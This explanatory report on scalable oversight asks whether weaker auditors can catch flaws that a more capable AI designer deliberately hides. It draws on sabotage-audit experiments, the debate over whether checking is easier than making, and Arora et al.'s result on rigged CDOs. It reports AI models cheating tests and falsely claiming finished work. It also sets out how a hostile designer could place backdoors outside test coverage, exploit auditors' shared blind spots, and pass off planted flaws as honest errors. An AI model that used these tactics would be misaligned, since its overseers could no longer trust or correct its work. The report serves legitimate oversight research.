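# Can weaker auditors detect flaws deliberately hidden in complex AI-designed artifacts?

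## The question: hidden flaws, weaker auditors and what counts as catching one

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people or weaker AI systems can reliably judge the work of more capable AI systems. Deliberate defects are a particularly difficult case. An AI system might write a program, train another model or run a research project, build a flaw into the result and try to hide it. In this report, the designer is the person or AI system that makes something, the artifact is what the designer hands over for use, and the auditor is whoever has to judge it. A planted flaw is a defect that the designer put in on purpose and tries to hide.

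In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, had an AI model translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that over 11 days, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once under a single engineer and added just over a million lines. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. A million lines is too much to read closely in 11 days, so Sumner relied mostly on a test suite with about a million checks and on other copies of Claude told to look for bugs in the first copies' work. Sumner also read a good deal of the code. The team has since found and fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced.

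Nothing in that account hints at sabotage. But suppose the model had wanted to slip something in. Would the same checks have found it?

Bun is an extreme case of a common practice. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say AI writes at least 75% of their new code. It also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who admits he barely looks at raw code any more. The paper traces the term "scalable oversight" to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who used it to mean making good use of a small amount of human attention when training an AI system. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were using it to mean supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires.

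The usual proposals try to compensate for the overseer's weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions giving overseers more computing power and having several capable systems debate each other, but warns that both approaches may not scale to superhuman systems. Much of this research aims at a better training signal, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, whereas a person using an AI system often just has to accept or refuse one answer. Sumner faced that choice. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading lab has used a scalable oversight protocol in production.

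### Mistakes and planted flaws

Most of the 19 faults in Bun came from code that looks alike in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, code that the program needed was written inside a check. Zig runs that check in every build, but Rust's release builds omit it, so the code inside it didn't run. An auditor who knows this pattern can search for it. A large test suite will also catch many instances, because honest mistakes occur without regard to what the tests cover. But a designer who wants to hide a flaw can read the tests first and put it in a place they don't cover.

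Suppose an honest mistake makes a program fail on one input in 10,000. A million random tests will hit it about a hundred times. If the designer instead makes the program misbehave only when the input is one particular 64-bit number, the chance that a million random tests include that number is about one in 18 trillion. Running ten times as many tests raises the chance to only about one in 1.8 trillion. A flaw that appears only on inputs its maker can recognise or produce is called a backdoor.

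Computer security developed around the difference between accidental failures and deliberate ones. In the foreword to *Security Engineering* (2001), Bruce Schneier contrasts "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, with "Satan's computer", where an intelligent adversary makes them go wrong at the worst moment. Financial auditors make the same distinction. The UK's Financial Reporting Council separates fraud from error by intent and deception. Its *ISA (UK) 240 (Revised May 2021)* warns that auditors may be more likely to miss fraud than error, because the people behind fraud forge records, collude and lie to them, and that procedures good at finding errors may not find fraud. The standard also requires auditors to make their choice and timing of procedures partly unpredictable, which helps mainly when someone is planning around the audit.

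Concealment makes the problem hard, more than bad intent does. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested the company's audit on three models trained as saboteurs but not trained to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and raised no false alarm on two benign models. This is a useful baseline, but five models is a small sample and none of them was trying to get past the auditor.

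The line between error and fraud is blurrier for AI systems than for accountants. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when developers train a system on human approval, the mistakes that survive are concentrated among those human reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the system has no wish to deceive. They don't measure this effect, but their argument seems hard to dismiss. It implies that an auditor's record of catching ordinary human errors may overstate how well the auditor would catch an AI system's errors, even when nobody has planted a flaw.

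### What an auditor can achieve, and with what access

"Catching" a flaw can mean detecting, locating or removing it, and an auditor can do one without the others. Detection means telling that somebody has tampered with the artifact, location means finding where, and removal means making the artifact safe. An auditor might notice that a trained model behaves oddly without knowing which of its billions of numbers cause the behavior. A team might also remove a flaw it never knew about when it rewrites that part of the artifact for another reason.

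Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, scored the first two separately. A human expert ran AI safety experiments and sabotaged some of them, and 25 auditors with AI assistance then had to say which ones were sabotaged and how. To get full credit for naming a flaw, an auditor had to describe it precisely enough that the proposed fix would work, and auditors managed this in 17% of their opportunities. In one project, four of five auditors fully identified one serious flaw, but nobody found the other two serious ones. A team that acted on those audits would have fixed the first flaw, but its result would still have been distorted by the other two.

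An auditor can show that a flaw exists by pointing to it, but showing that an artifact has no flaws is harder, because the auditor must rule them out everywhere they could be. Anderson, Irvine and Schell, writing about the subversion of military and civilian computer systems, treat proving the absence of flaws as the most fundamental part of the security problem.

Auditors can catch a flaw before an artifact is used, by inspecting it, or afterwards, by working back from the consequences. Catching it afterwards is often tolerable for a program like Bun, because a crash is visible, engineers can trace it and a patch undoes the damage. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research on whether an AI system is safe can't rely on fixing mistakes later, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a lab to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. But inspection before use is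 also becoming harder. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before deployment.

Auditors also differ in how much access they have. With black-box access, an auditor can only supply inputs and observe outputs, as Bun's test suite did. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the code, or a model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its internal activity, although reading the weights directly reveals almost nothing. The auditors in the sabotage experiment also had a log of file changes and commands from the work itself. Outside evaluators of AI companies cannot count on that much access. Bodkin and colleagues note that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such evaluators, does not require access to the underlying code, the development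 process or the people involved. A failure by a black-box auditor is therefore weak evidence about what a white-box auditor could do.

### False alarms and base rates

Auditors usually end up with a degree of suspicion rather than a verdict. Researchers often summarise how well an auditor does with AUROC, the chance that the auditor rates a random tampered artifact as more suspicious than a random honest one. Suppose an auditor gives suspicion scores of 70 and 40 to two tampered artifacts, and 50, 30 and 20 to three honest ones. The tampered artifact has the higher score in five of the six tampered-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.0. The human auditors of Shenoy and colleagues reached 0.59, with an uncertainty range of 0.37 to 0.77, so guessing is well inside the range.

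To act on a suspicion score, somebody has to choose a threshold. When Shenoy and colleagues counted a score of at least 54% as a flag, the auditors caught 51% of the sabotaged projects and raised false alarms on 31% of the honest ones. At a threshold of 30%, they caught 82% and raised false alarms on 73%.

Half the projects in that experiment were bad, roughly. In ordinary use the share would presumably be far smaller, and this changes what a flag is worth. Suppose designers have tampered with one artifact in 1,000, and an auditor catches 80% of those while flagging 10% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 artifacts:

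| | Tampered | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,990 | 10,070 |
| Passed | 20 | 89,910 | 89,930 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 10,070 flagged artifacts, or 0.8%, have been tampered with. The share is this low because tampering is rare to begin with. The auditor's detection and false alarm rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.85, far above what the human auditors achieved, and a flag raises the odds of tampering about eightfold. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to about 0.08%. Shenoy and colleagues make the same calculation for their own auditors: if 1% of projects involved sabotage, about 1.6% of flagged audits would be right.

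An obvious remedy is to audit the flagged artifacts again. If each repeat audit had the same error rates as the first, and its errors were unrelated to those of earlier audits, 64 bad artifacts and 999 honest ones would remain flagged after the second audit, so 6% of the flags would be real. A third audit would raise this to 34%, but the three audits together would miss almost half of the bad artifacts.

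### When repetition helps

The same assumption underlies the more hopeful idea that a designer who keeps planting flaws must eventually be caught. If an auditor catches each flaw with probability *c*, independently of the others, then all *n* flaws go undetected with probability (1 − *c*)^*n*. With a 50% catch rate and ten flaws, that probability is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

But an average catch rate of 50% can come about in other ways. If *c* varies between designers' methods and is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the average is still 50%, but all ten flaws get through 9% of the time. If instead the auditor catches every flaw of one type and none of another, and half of all designers use each type, all ten get through half the time. For a given average catch rate, this kind of variation can only raise the chance that all ten get through. A designer who knows which type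 the auditor misses will use only that type, and all ten will get through every time.

Real auditors seem to share blind spots. In the experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, a single audit missed a given flaw 74% of the time, and each flaw faced between three and six audits. If the misses had been independent and all flaws equally hard, about a quarter of the flaws would have escaped every auditor, but 16 of the 33 (48%) did.

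The worry is greater with AI auditors, because the auditor may be a copy of the designer. Sumner gave the reviewing copies of Claude only the changed code, without the first copy's reasoning, and told them to assume the code was wrong. This plausibly prevents the first copy's reasoning from swaying a reviewer, but it cannot do much about flaws the copies miss because of their shared training. Bowkis and colleagues describe how the problem could affect a whole body of research. In their example, an AI system produces ten papers, each with evidence that the system's successor is safe, and all ten rest on the same unstated assumption about how AI systems behave. A reader who counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

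### Pools, tranches and lemons

Outside computing, the closest large-scale precedent is probably the market in mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis of 2008. Lenders make home loans, and a bank pools many of these loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. The bank usually divides the claims into slices, or tranches, with the junior slice taking losses first and the senior slice last. A rating agency such as Moody's grades each slice for its risk of default, for a fee that the bank usually pays. Retirement funds and other cautious investors, who would not buy an individual mortgage, buy the senior slices. A security that draws its payments from a pool of debts in this way is called a collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, and banks also built CDOs out of slices of other CDOs.

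*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011) gives a simple example in which a bank holds 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million or, if the borrower defaults, nothing. With a default rate of 10%, the pool should yield $90 million. The bank sells a senior slice with a claim to the first $80 million and keeps the rest. The senior slice loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default, which has a chance below one in 1,000 if they default independently. Arora and colleagues call independence "a big if". If the borrowers instead all default together or not at all, the senior slice pays nothing one time in ten. Shared blind spots create the same problem for the auditor.

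The bank knows its loans better than the buyer does, which puts the trade at risk. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars, and Arora and colleagues give a numerical example. A working car is worth $1,000, but one car in five is a lemon, which looks fine but is worthless. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer at most $800. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only lemons remain, and buyers who realize this offer nothing. Warranties, repair records and a good reputation can rescue the trade because they let an honest seller show that a car is good.

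Slicing was also supposed to help. If the true default rate in the example is 15% and the buyer does not know it, the senior slice loses only about $150,000 of its $80 million on average, although its chance of paying in full drops to about 93% (Arora and colleagues put it at 99.9%, which is too high). The junior slice loses about half its value. So the bank's private knowledge matters mostly for the junior slice, which the bank keeps, and its willingness to keep that slice signals that the loans are good. In practice, much could still go wrong between borrower and investor; Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in an overview for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, count seven informational frictions.

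This case resembles AI oversight fairly closely. The makers knew more than the buyers, the products were too complex to check in full, and the buyers relied on auditors who earned fees for vouching. Arora and colleagues proved, assuming a widely believed conjecture, that a buyer with realistic computing power may be unable to tell a rigged set of CDOs from an honest one. The resemblance fails when it comes to ability. Banks had better information than their customers, but their staff were not far more intelligent, and a large investor could hire people just as able. An auditor of a sufficiently advanced AI designer would be less able than the designer as well as less informed.

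## Informal arguments about whether checking is easier than making

A weaker auditor's main hope is that judging a piece of work takes less ability than producing it. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), thinks it takes much less in almost every field of research and engineering. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks this looks true because people mostly think of problems whose solutions are easy to check. They and others have argued about this in blog posts and comment threads, usually without saying whether the maker is honest, careless or hostile, even though several of the arguments work for some kinds of maker but not others.

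### Problems with easy checks

Examples supporting Christiano's side are easy to find. A physicist who could never have come up with general relativity can compare its predictions with observations. A customer who couldn't design a graphics chip can run programs on one and time them. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds Sudoku puzzles and websites like Instagram. A team of engineers needs years to write such a site, but a visitor can quickly tell whether it works.

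Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that for some problems checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Wentworth objects that NP includes only problems with easy checking by definition. The conjecture therefore means only that checking is easier than solving for some problems where checking is easy, which is much less encouraging.

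Wentworth's counterexample concerns programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But no program can determine, for every program, whether it halts. Alan Turing published the essential argument in 1936. Suppose a checker always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "loops forever". The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

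One objection to this example is that it compares two different jobs. The maker needs only one program and can pick a simple one, while the checker must handle any program anyone submits. By that standard, even judging whether a pile of sand is more than six inches tall is harder than making one that is. Anyone can make a pile that is clearly tall enough, but judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches requires very precise instruments and a precise definition of "tall". Unlike an honest designer, a hostile one has a reason to submit a borderline pile. The program in Turing's proof is an extreme case, because its author built it around the checker's own procedure. The halting example therefore has little relevance to careless designers but more to hostile ones.

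How hard an artifact is to check also depends heavily on what the designer hands over with it. For example, it is easy to make a large number that is the product of exactly two primes by picking two large primes and multiplying them. Someone who receives only the product has no known quick way to confirm that it has this form. But if the maker also sends the two primes, the recipient can quickly test that each is prime and that they multiply to the number, and a false pair will always fail.

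Anyone who knows the input that triggers a backdoor can easily demonstrate that the program contains one. It is usually harder to show that a program has no backdoor, because that claim covers every possible input. Sometimes a designer can supply a mathematical proof about the whole program, but somebody first has to state exactly what the program should do.

### Not knowing what to check

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, extends the argument from computer science to consumer goods. Wentworth argues that a thorough investigation of almost any household object will turn up defects that the buyer would gladly have paid to avoid but never noticed, so makers have little reason to fix them. One example, which Wentworth and Christiano have debated at some length, is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. A buyer standing in front of it feels cold air, but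 the machine blows some of the room's air out through the hose, and warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. A buyer who doesn't think about air pressure will not look for this problem.

Wentworth expects AI systems that do alignment research for us to produce work that is bad in ways the people who ordered it never thought to check. Wentworth thinks Christiano is almost certainly wrong about how easy checking is, but still sees a significant chance that handing most alignment research to AI would succeed.

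Several readers replied that Wentworth had attacked the claim that checking is easy, whereas Christiano's claim is that checking is easier than making. A person who overlooks a chair's faults still couldn't build a better one from scratch. This reply seems to describe Christiano's view fairly, but neither claim is enough for a weaker auditor. Suppose checking a design takes a tenth of the work of making it, and the designer produces one design a day. An auditor who works at a hundredth of the designer's speed will need ten days to check each one. And if the auditor lacks ability rather than speed, more time may not help at all.

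A customer's quick look at a website also misses most of what a security auditor wants to know. Seeing that photos load and messages arrive gives no evidence about whether a particular string of characters logs a stranger into any account. The discussion under Wentworth's essay includes the example of a client who pays a contractor for a large piece of C code and wants to know that it does the job and has no security holes. Tools exist for proving such things, but writing down precisely what the client wants can take as much work as writing the code.

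Waiting for consequences doesn't always help either. Another example from the same discussion is a product that works only if 100 workers all do their parts correctly. If it fails at launch, a worker who built one connector still cannot tell whether the connector was to blame, so a saboteur among the 100 would be hard to identify.

Wentworth's narrower claim is harder to dismiss. If a system's safety depends on even one property that nobody can check, that property blocks delegation, even if all the others are easy to check. Wentworth's candidates include strategic deception and whether the system builds another AI. One answer is that deception comes in many forms, some of which developers can test for, and that they can learn from each form they find how their training goes wrong and change the training. This works best if AI systems try the detectable forms first, while they are still weak.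 A designer that is already capable and knows the tests would use a form of deception that the tests don't cover.

### Sending work back

An overseer can reject an artifact that is too hard to check and ask for another. Suppose an overseer asks for a program that halts and receives one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic. The program halts only if the axioms are inconsistent. Hardly anyone believes they are, but if they are consistent, no proof from the axioms themselves can show it. The overseer can ask for a different program without settling the question. Similarly, many websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because it is hard to tell whether a given piece is harmless. They accept a much simpler formatting language instead, in which most of the harmful things are impossible to write.

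This is a good answer to the halting example as stated. If designs are easy to produce, an overseer can reject many good ones as long as almost no bad ones get through. But the overseer then loses every artifact that is both good and too complicated to judge, and with a very capable designer those may be the most valuable.

The reply that reviewers can send work back is weaker against deception. A reader of Wentworth's essay distinguishes work whose correctness the reviewer doubts from work the reviewer confidently misjudges. Sending work back deals with the first kind, but a hostile designer will aim for the second by looking for a flaw that fools both the reviewer and the reviewer's tools.

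Repeated requests also give the designer more chances to get a bad artifact past the auditor. Suppose an auditor wrongly passes 1% of the bad artifacts it sees. If the designer submits 100 different bad artifacts, and the auditor's errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A designer that learns from each rejection will do better. The overseer could refuse to deal with a designer after a few failures, but honest designers also submit work that is hard to follow, so a strict rule would exclude many of them.

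### How much catching is enough

Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, but reviewers don't have to find every mistake. If they faced a death sentence for each error they missed, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. People more hopeful about checking reply that under the same penalty for including an error, nobody would be competent to write papers either. On this view, delegation requires a meaningful chance of detecting fraud, not near-certainty.

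Whether a meaningful chance of being caught deters a hostile designer depends on the stakes. Suppose the designer gains *G* from a flaw that goes unnoticed and loses *L* if the auditor catches it, which happens with probability *c*. A designer that weighs these will plant the flaw when (1 − *c*)*G* is greater than *cL*, so the auditor can deter it only if *c* exceeds *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain and loss are equal, a catch rate just above 50% is enough. If the gain is 99 times the loss, the auditor needs to catch more than 99% of flaws. An accountant considering embezzlement has a career and years of freedom to lose, but an AI system that expects its developer to replace it soon may have little to lose, and it would gain a great deal from a flaw that gave it lasting control of something important.

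Catching an AI saboteur is useful even if it deters nobody. Copies of an AI model are identical, so one confirmed case casts suspicion on all of them, whereas a fraud at one company is weak evidence about the staff of another. The developer can then stop using the model and study what went wrong in training. This is probably the best argument for imperfect audits, though it assumes that the developer acts on the discovery. A commenter on Wentworth's essay thought an AI company would more likely than not willingly deploy many systems that it knew to be deceptive.

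### Using a second AI to find the hole

A hostile designer can also choose where to put a single flaw and spend all its effort hiding it there, while the auditor has to spread its effort over the whole artifact.

Optimists reply by applying the original argument a second time. It is extremely hard to tell whether a large program has a security hole, but fairly easy to confirm a correct report of one by carrying out the attack. Overseers could therefore have a second AI search for holes, and would only need to judge its reports. If this AI is about as capable as the one that designed the program, the overseers' weakness matters much less. Testing each attack also protects them from a searcher that invents holes, since an attack on an invented hole won't work.

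If the searcher reports nothing, overseers can't tell whether the program has no hole, or the searcher missed one, or it found one and didn't report it. They can fix every hole it reports and still not know whether others remain. They can plant holes of their own to see whether the searcher reports them, but that tests it only on holes that people can think of. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, is partly an attempt to give the searcher a reason to report what it finds.

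People also disagree about whether some flaws remain hard to recognise even after someone points them out. Optimists have asked for an example in software. Sceptics answer that people would mostly fail to notice such flaws, so the lack of examples is very weak evidence against them. But difficulty varies, so if some flaws are impossible to confirm, others should take an expert an hour, ten hours or 100 hours to confirm, and people could look for those. They could also look at cases where the truth eventually becomes clear, such as when someone uses a disputed security hole to break in. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and a layperson can apparently recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone points it out.

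This side of the argument seems stronger, at least for short programs that people write. Sceptics also mention juries, which often reach the wrong verdict even after hearing the lawyers point out flaws in each other's cases. But juries may err for other reasons, such as getting unclear instructions from the court or choosing to ignore them, so the comparison doesn't show much.

### Convincing arguments with holes in them

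Code at least allows a demonstration, but much alignment research consists of arguments. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, worries that people accept arguments too easily. An AI system might propose a way to make its successors safe, with reasoning that looks good but contains a hidden flaw. Turning the reasoning into mathematics is only a partial solution, because somebody still has to judge informally whether the mathematical concepts match what people care about. If people train themselves to keep looking for flaws, they also need some way to decide when to stop.

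Dai's examples come from philosophy and cryptography. Cryptographers widely regard AES, a standard method of encryption, as secure, though nobody has proved it. Dai guesses that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort already spent on learning to recognise a good cipher, which included discovering the kinds of attack a cipher must withstand. An optimist can reply that an expert with this knowledge will judge a new cipher more easily than invent one. This is compatible with Dai's estimate, because the field built up its expertise over decades and can reuse it on each new cipher. If an AI designer works in a way that nobody has seen before, its auditors may have to build their expertise from scratch.

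In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a flawed proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years. Kempe used the fact that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. He set that country aside, supposed that four colours suffice for the rest, and then put it back. If its neighbours used only three colours, it could take the fourth. If they used all four, Kempe freed one by swapping two colours throughout a connected chain of countries.

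The swap works when the country has four neighbours. With five, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps at once. Each is harmless by itself, but the first can change the chain that the second relies on. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890 with a map on which the method fails. He also showed that Kempe's idea does prove five colours are enough. The four-colour theorem is true, but a correct proof came only in 1976, with the help of a computer.

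Kempe wasn't trying to deceive anyone, and his readers had the complete argument and included people at least as able as he was, so they were better placed than the auditor of an advanced AI system would be. But most of them probably weren't looking for a mistake, so the eleven years reflect a lack of attention as well as the difficulty of finding the gap. Once Heawood had drawn the map, other mathematicians could work through the colours and see the problem, as the hopeful side would predict.

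### Trouble without a saboteur

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute applied similar worries to a specific plan. Developers first confirm that their current AI agents are not scheming, which means strategically pursuing a hidden aim. They then use those agents to study the next generation and estimate the chance that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the next generation takes over more of the research. Bowkis and colleagues set aside deliberate sabotage and argue that honest agents could still lead the developers to a confident, badly wrong conclusion.

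Bowkis and colleagues' argument is about tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. This excludes proving a theorem, which has clear criteria, and saying whether a picture contains a bus, which doesn't but is easy to judge anyway. It includes deciding what a test shows about safety. Developers cannot put a powerful system where it could do serious harm to see what it does, so they measure something else, such as its honesty in an artificial setting. Somebody must then judge how far the result carries over to situations where the system could do serious harm.

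People make errors on such tasks too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot, partly because they may not look like human ones. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

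The paper offers little direct evidence that such errors already escape reviewers. It cites developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. But Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, though they predict that errors will get harder to catch.

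Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining results, because comparing papers two at a time may not reveal how their errors are linked. Suppose each of three papers has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both wrong or both right. Any two of them are both wrong a quarter of the time, just as if their errors were unrelated. But all three are also wrong together a quarter of the time, compared with an eighth if their errors were unrelated. Most proposals for scalable oversight split a big question into smaller ones and combine the answers, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that none of these proposals yet handles uncertain answers whose errors are linked in this way.

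A hostile designer would make all this worse. It could put flaws where honest errors already escape review, and if an auditor found one, the designer could pass it off as another honest error. In a field where serious mistakes are common, finding one is weak evidence that it was deliberate.

One response to Wentworth is that people should hand the work over to AI anyway. Suppose they have an AI twice as capable as themselves and must soon align one four times as capable. If they have failed to align the first, more research by humans alone probably won't save them, and if they have succeeded, its help must improve their odds. This argument takes the pace of AI progress as given, so it leaves out the option of waiting. It also barely addresses the risk that, if Bowkis and colleagues are right, even a well-meaning assistant could persuade its overseers to trust an unsafe successor.

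### What experiments could settle

Nobody in this dispute doubts Turing's proof, and an experiment cannot determine how large a risk of missed sabotage is worth taking. But several of the disagreements come down to quantities that researchers can measure:

- how often an auditor catches a flaw that somebody has tried to hide
- how long a weaker auditor needs to confirm a true report of a flaw, and how often it believes a false one
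- whether a second AI finds what the first has hidden, and whether different auditors miss the same flaws
- how these results change as the designer pulls further ahead of the auditor

If Christiano is right, confirming a reported flaw should stay fairly easy even when finding it is hard. If Wentworth is right, auditors should do worst on properties they didn't know to check, and helping them with checks they already had in mind shouldn't make much difference.

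Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one AI hide errors in a body of research while a second team, with AI assistance, tries to catch them. They also suggest using tasks that an expert can judge and a beginner cannot, so that researchers can use the expert's verdict to measure how well a method helps the beginner. Either design needs somebody who knows the right answer, so an experiment can include flaws that its auditors miss but not flaws that everyone involved would miss. For those, researchers can only extrapolate from how catch rates change as the gap in ability widens.

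## A proof that limited buyers cannot detect tampering in mortgage securities

A proof can cover every auditor of a certain kind, so it can address flaws that everyone in an experiment would miss. In October 2009 the computer scientists Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and Rong Ge and the economist Markus Brunnermeier circulated such a proof in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*. If a conjecture about random graphs holds, a bank can arrange the bad loans in its collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) so that no buyer limited to polynomial-time computing will notice, even one who sees exactly which loans are in each CDO.

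A seller can easily write a contract that nobody else can price. Arora and colleagues describe one that contains a 1,000-digit number and pays only if the last digit of one of the number's factors equals next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number. The seller made the number by multiplying the factors together, so he knows roughly what the contract is worth, but no buyer can work it out. A sensible buyer would refuse such an odd contract, just as an overseer can send back code that is needlessly hard to read. The CDO result is more troubling because the rigged product looks ordinary.

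### How a bank can hide its lemons

In the model, a bank holds *N* classes of loans, such as loans from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Each loan in a good class has a 50% chance of paying. Some classes are lemons, and every loan in them defaults. The bank knows which classes are lemons, but the buyer knows only that their number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2*n*.

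The bank groups the loans into *M* securities. Each security holds *D* loans, each from a different class, and pays a fixed sum if few enough of them default and nothing otherwise. Arora and colleagues call this security a binary CDO and treat it as a simplified senior tranche.

Suppose there are 1,000 classes of 60 loans each, and each loan pays $1,000 unless it defaults. The bank makes 600 securities of 100 loans each. A security pays $35,000 if at most 65 of its loans default. Without lemons, about 50 loans in each security default, and more than 65 default only 0.09% of the time.

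Suppose 50 of the classes are lemons, so 3,000 of the 60,000 loans are bad. An honest bank would deal the loans out at random, putting about five lemons in each security. With exactly five in each, 0.37% of the securities fail. A dishonest bank could instead put 30 lemons into each of 100 securities and none into the other 500. Those 100 securities then fail 45% of the time, raising the overall failure rate to 7.6%.

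| | No lemons | Five lemons in every security | 30 lemons in each of 100 securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of securities that fail | 0.09% | 0.37% | 7.6% |
| Expected failures out of 600 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 46 |
| Buyers' expected loss compared with no lemons | none | $58,000 | $1.58 million |

If the bank had sold the loans directly, the 3,000 lemons would have cost buyers $1.5 million, because a good loan is worth $500 on average. Honest pooling removes nearly all of that loss, but rigged pooling makes it slightly larger. Each failed security costs the buyer $35,000, more than the $15,000 its 30 lemons would have been worth as good loans. The bank keeps whatever the good loans in a failed security pay.

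The trick works because the number of defaults in an honest security doesn't vary much. For a security with *D* loans, the standard deviation is √*D*/2, or 5 when *D* is 100, so a few times √*D* lemons are enough to push the number of defaults over the threshold. Arora and colleagues compare this to an election in which everyone votes at random, where a bloc of roughly √*n* out of *n* voters has a good chance of deciding the result. In larger securities, the bank needs a smaller share of the loans to be lemons. Three times √*D* is 30% of the loans when *D* is 100, but only 3% when *D* is 10,000.

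### Looking for the trap

A buyer can draw the whole set of securities as a graph, with a dot for each class of loans, a dot for each security, and a line wherever a security contains a loan from a class. The graph is bipartite, meaning that every line joins a class to a security. In the honest version of the example, about 500 lines connect the 50 lemon classes to any 100 securities. In the rigged version, 3,000 lines connect them to the 100 securities that the bank has tampered with, which Arora and colleagues call the "booby trap".

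The buyer doesn't know which classes are lemons, so they have to look for any group of classes that appears too often in any group of securities. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible set of 50 classes, and if none is over-represented, there is no trap. Random assignment almost never produces such an over-represented set, so a bank caught with one can't plausibly blame chance. But there are about 10^85 sets of 50 classes, far too many to check in practice.

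In an example this small, the buyer can catch the bank without trying them all. Two honest securities share 10 classes on average, while two rigged ones share about 23. A laptop can compare all 179,700 pairs of securities in seconds, and the rigged ones will stand out.

Other shortcuts fail even here. *A Linear-Time Approximation Scheme for the Densest Subgraph Problem* (2026) gives an algorithm for finding the part of a graph with the most lines per dot. It gets as close as desired to the best answer in time proportional to the size of the graph. But it would miss the trap, which has 20 lines per dot, because the whole graph has 37.5. Finding the part with the most lines per dot is easy, but finding a patch that is unusually dense for its size is hard.

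Comparing pairs of securities also stops working as the numbers grow. Suppose there are a million classes, 10,000 of them lemons, and 100,000 securities with 10,000 loans each. An honest security contains about 100 lemons. A rigged one contains 300 more, which raises its expected defaults by three standard deviations. Two honest securities share 100 classes on average, give or take 10, and two rigged ones share about 109. A buyer would not notice that difference among five billion pairs.

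A buyer can also test the graph as a whole, for example by counting how often two securities share the same two classes. Arora and colleagues survey the known tests and work out how small and thin a trap must be to escape each one. Their dense-subgraph assumption is that, within those limits, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a random graph from one with a planted trap noticeably better than guessing. This was almost the strongest assumption that the algorithms of the time allowed. A better algorithm would reduce the size of the traps a bank can hide.

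The assumption describes what happens as the numbers grow without limit, so it gives no running time for any particular set of securities. Arora and colleagues think most of the effects are already significant when the numbers are in the thousands, but don't work through a case of that size. A rough calculation suggests that, in the example with a million classes, their conditions for escaping the known tests would let the bank rig at most a few hundred of the 100,000 securities. The extra loss to buyers would then be smaller than the loss from buying the lemons directly. Tampering that is both well hidden and very costly to buyers seems to need much larger numbers.

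### What the trap costs, and who pays

Arora and colleagues measure the damage by the "lemon cost". This is the securities' expected payout with no lemons, minus their expected payout when there are 2*n* lemon classes, the most the buyer thinks possible, and the bank has placed them as harmfully as it can. As in Akerlof's used-car market, a bank with no lemons must accept this loss or leave the market.

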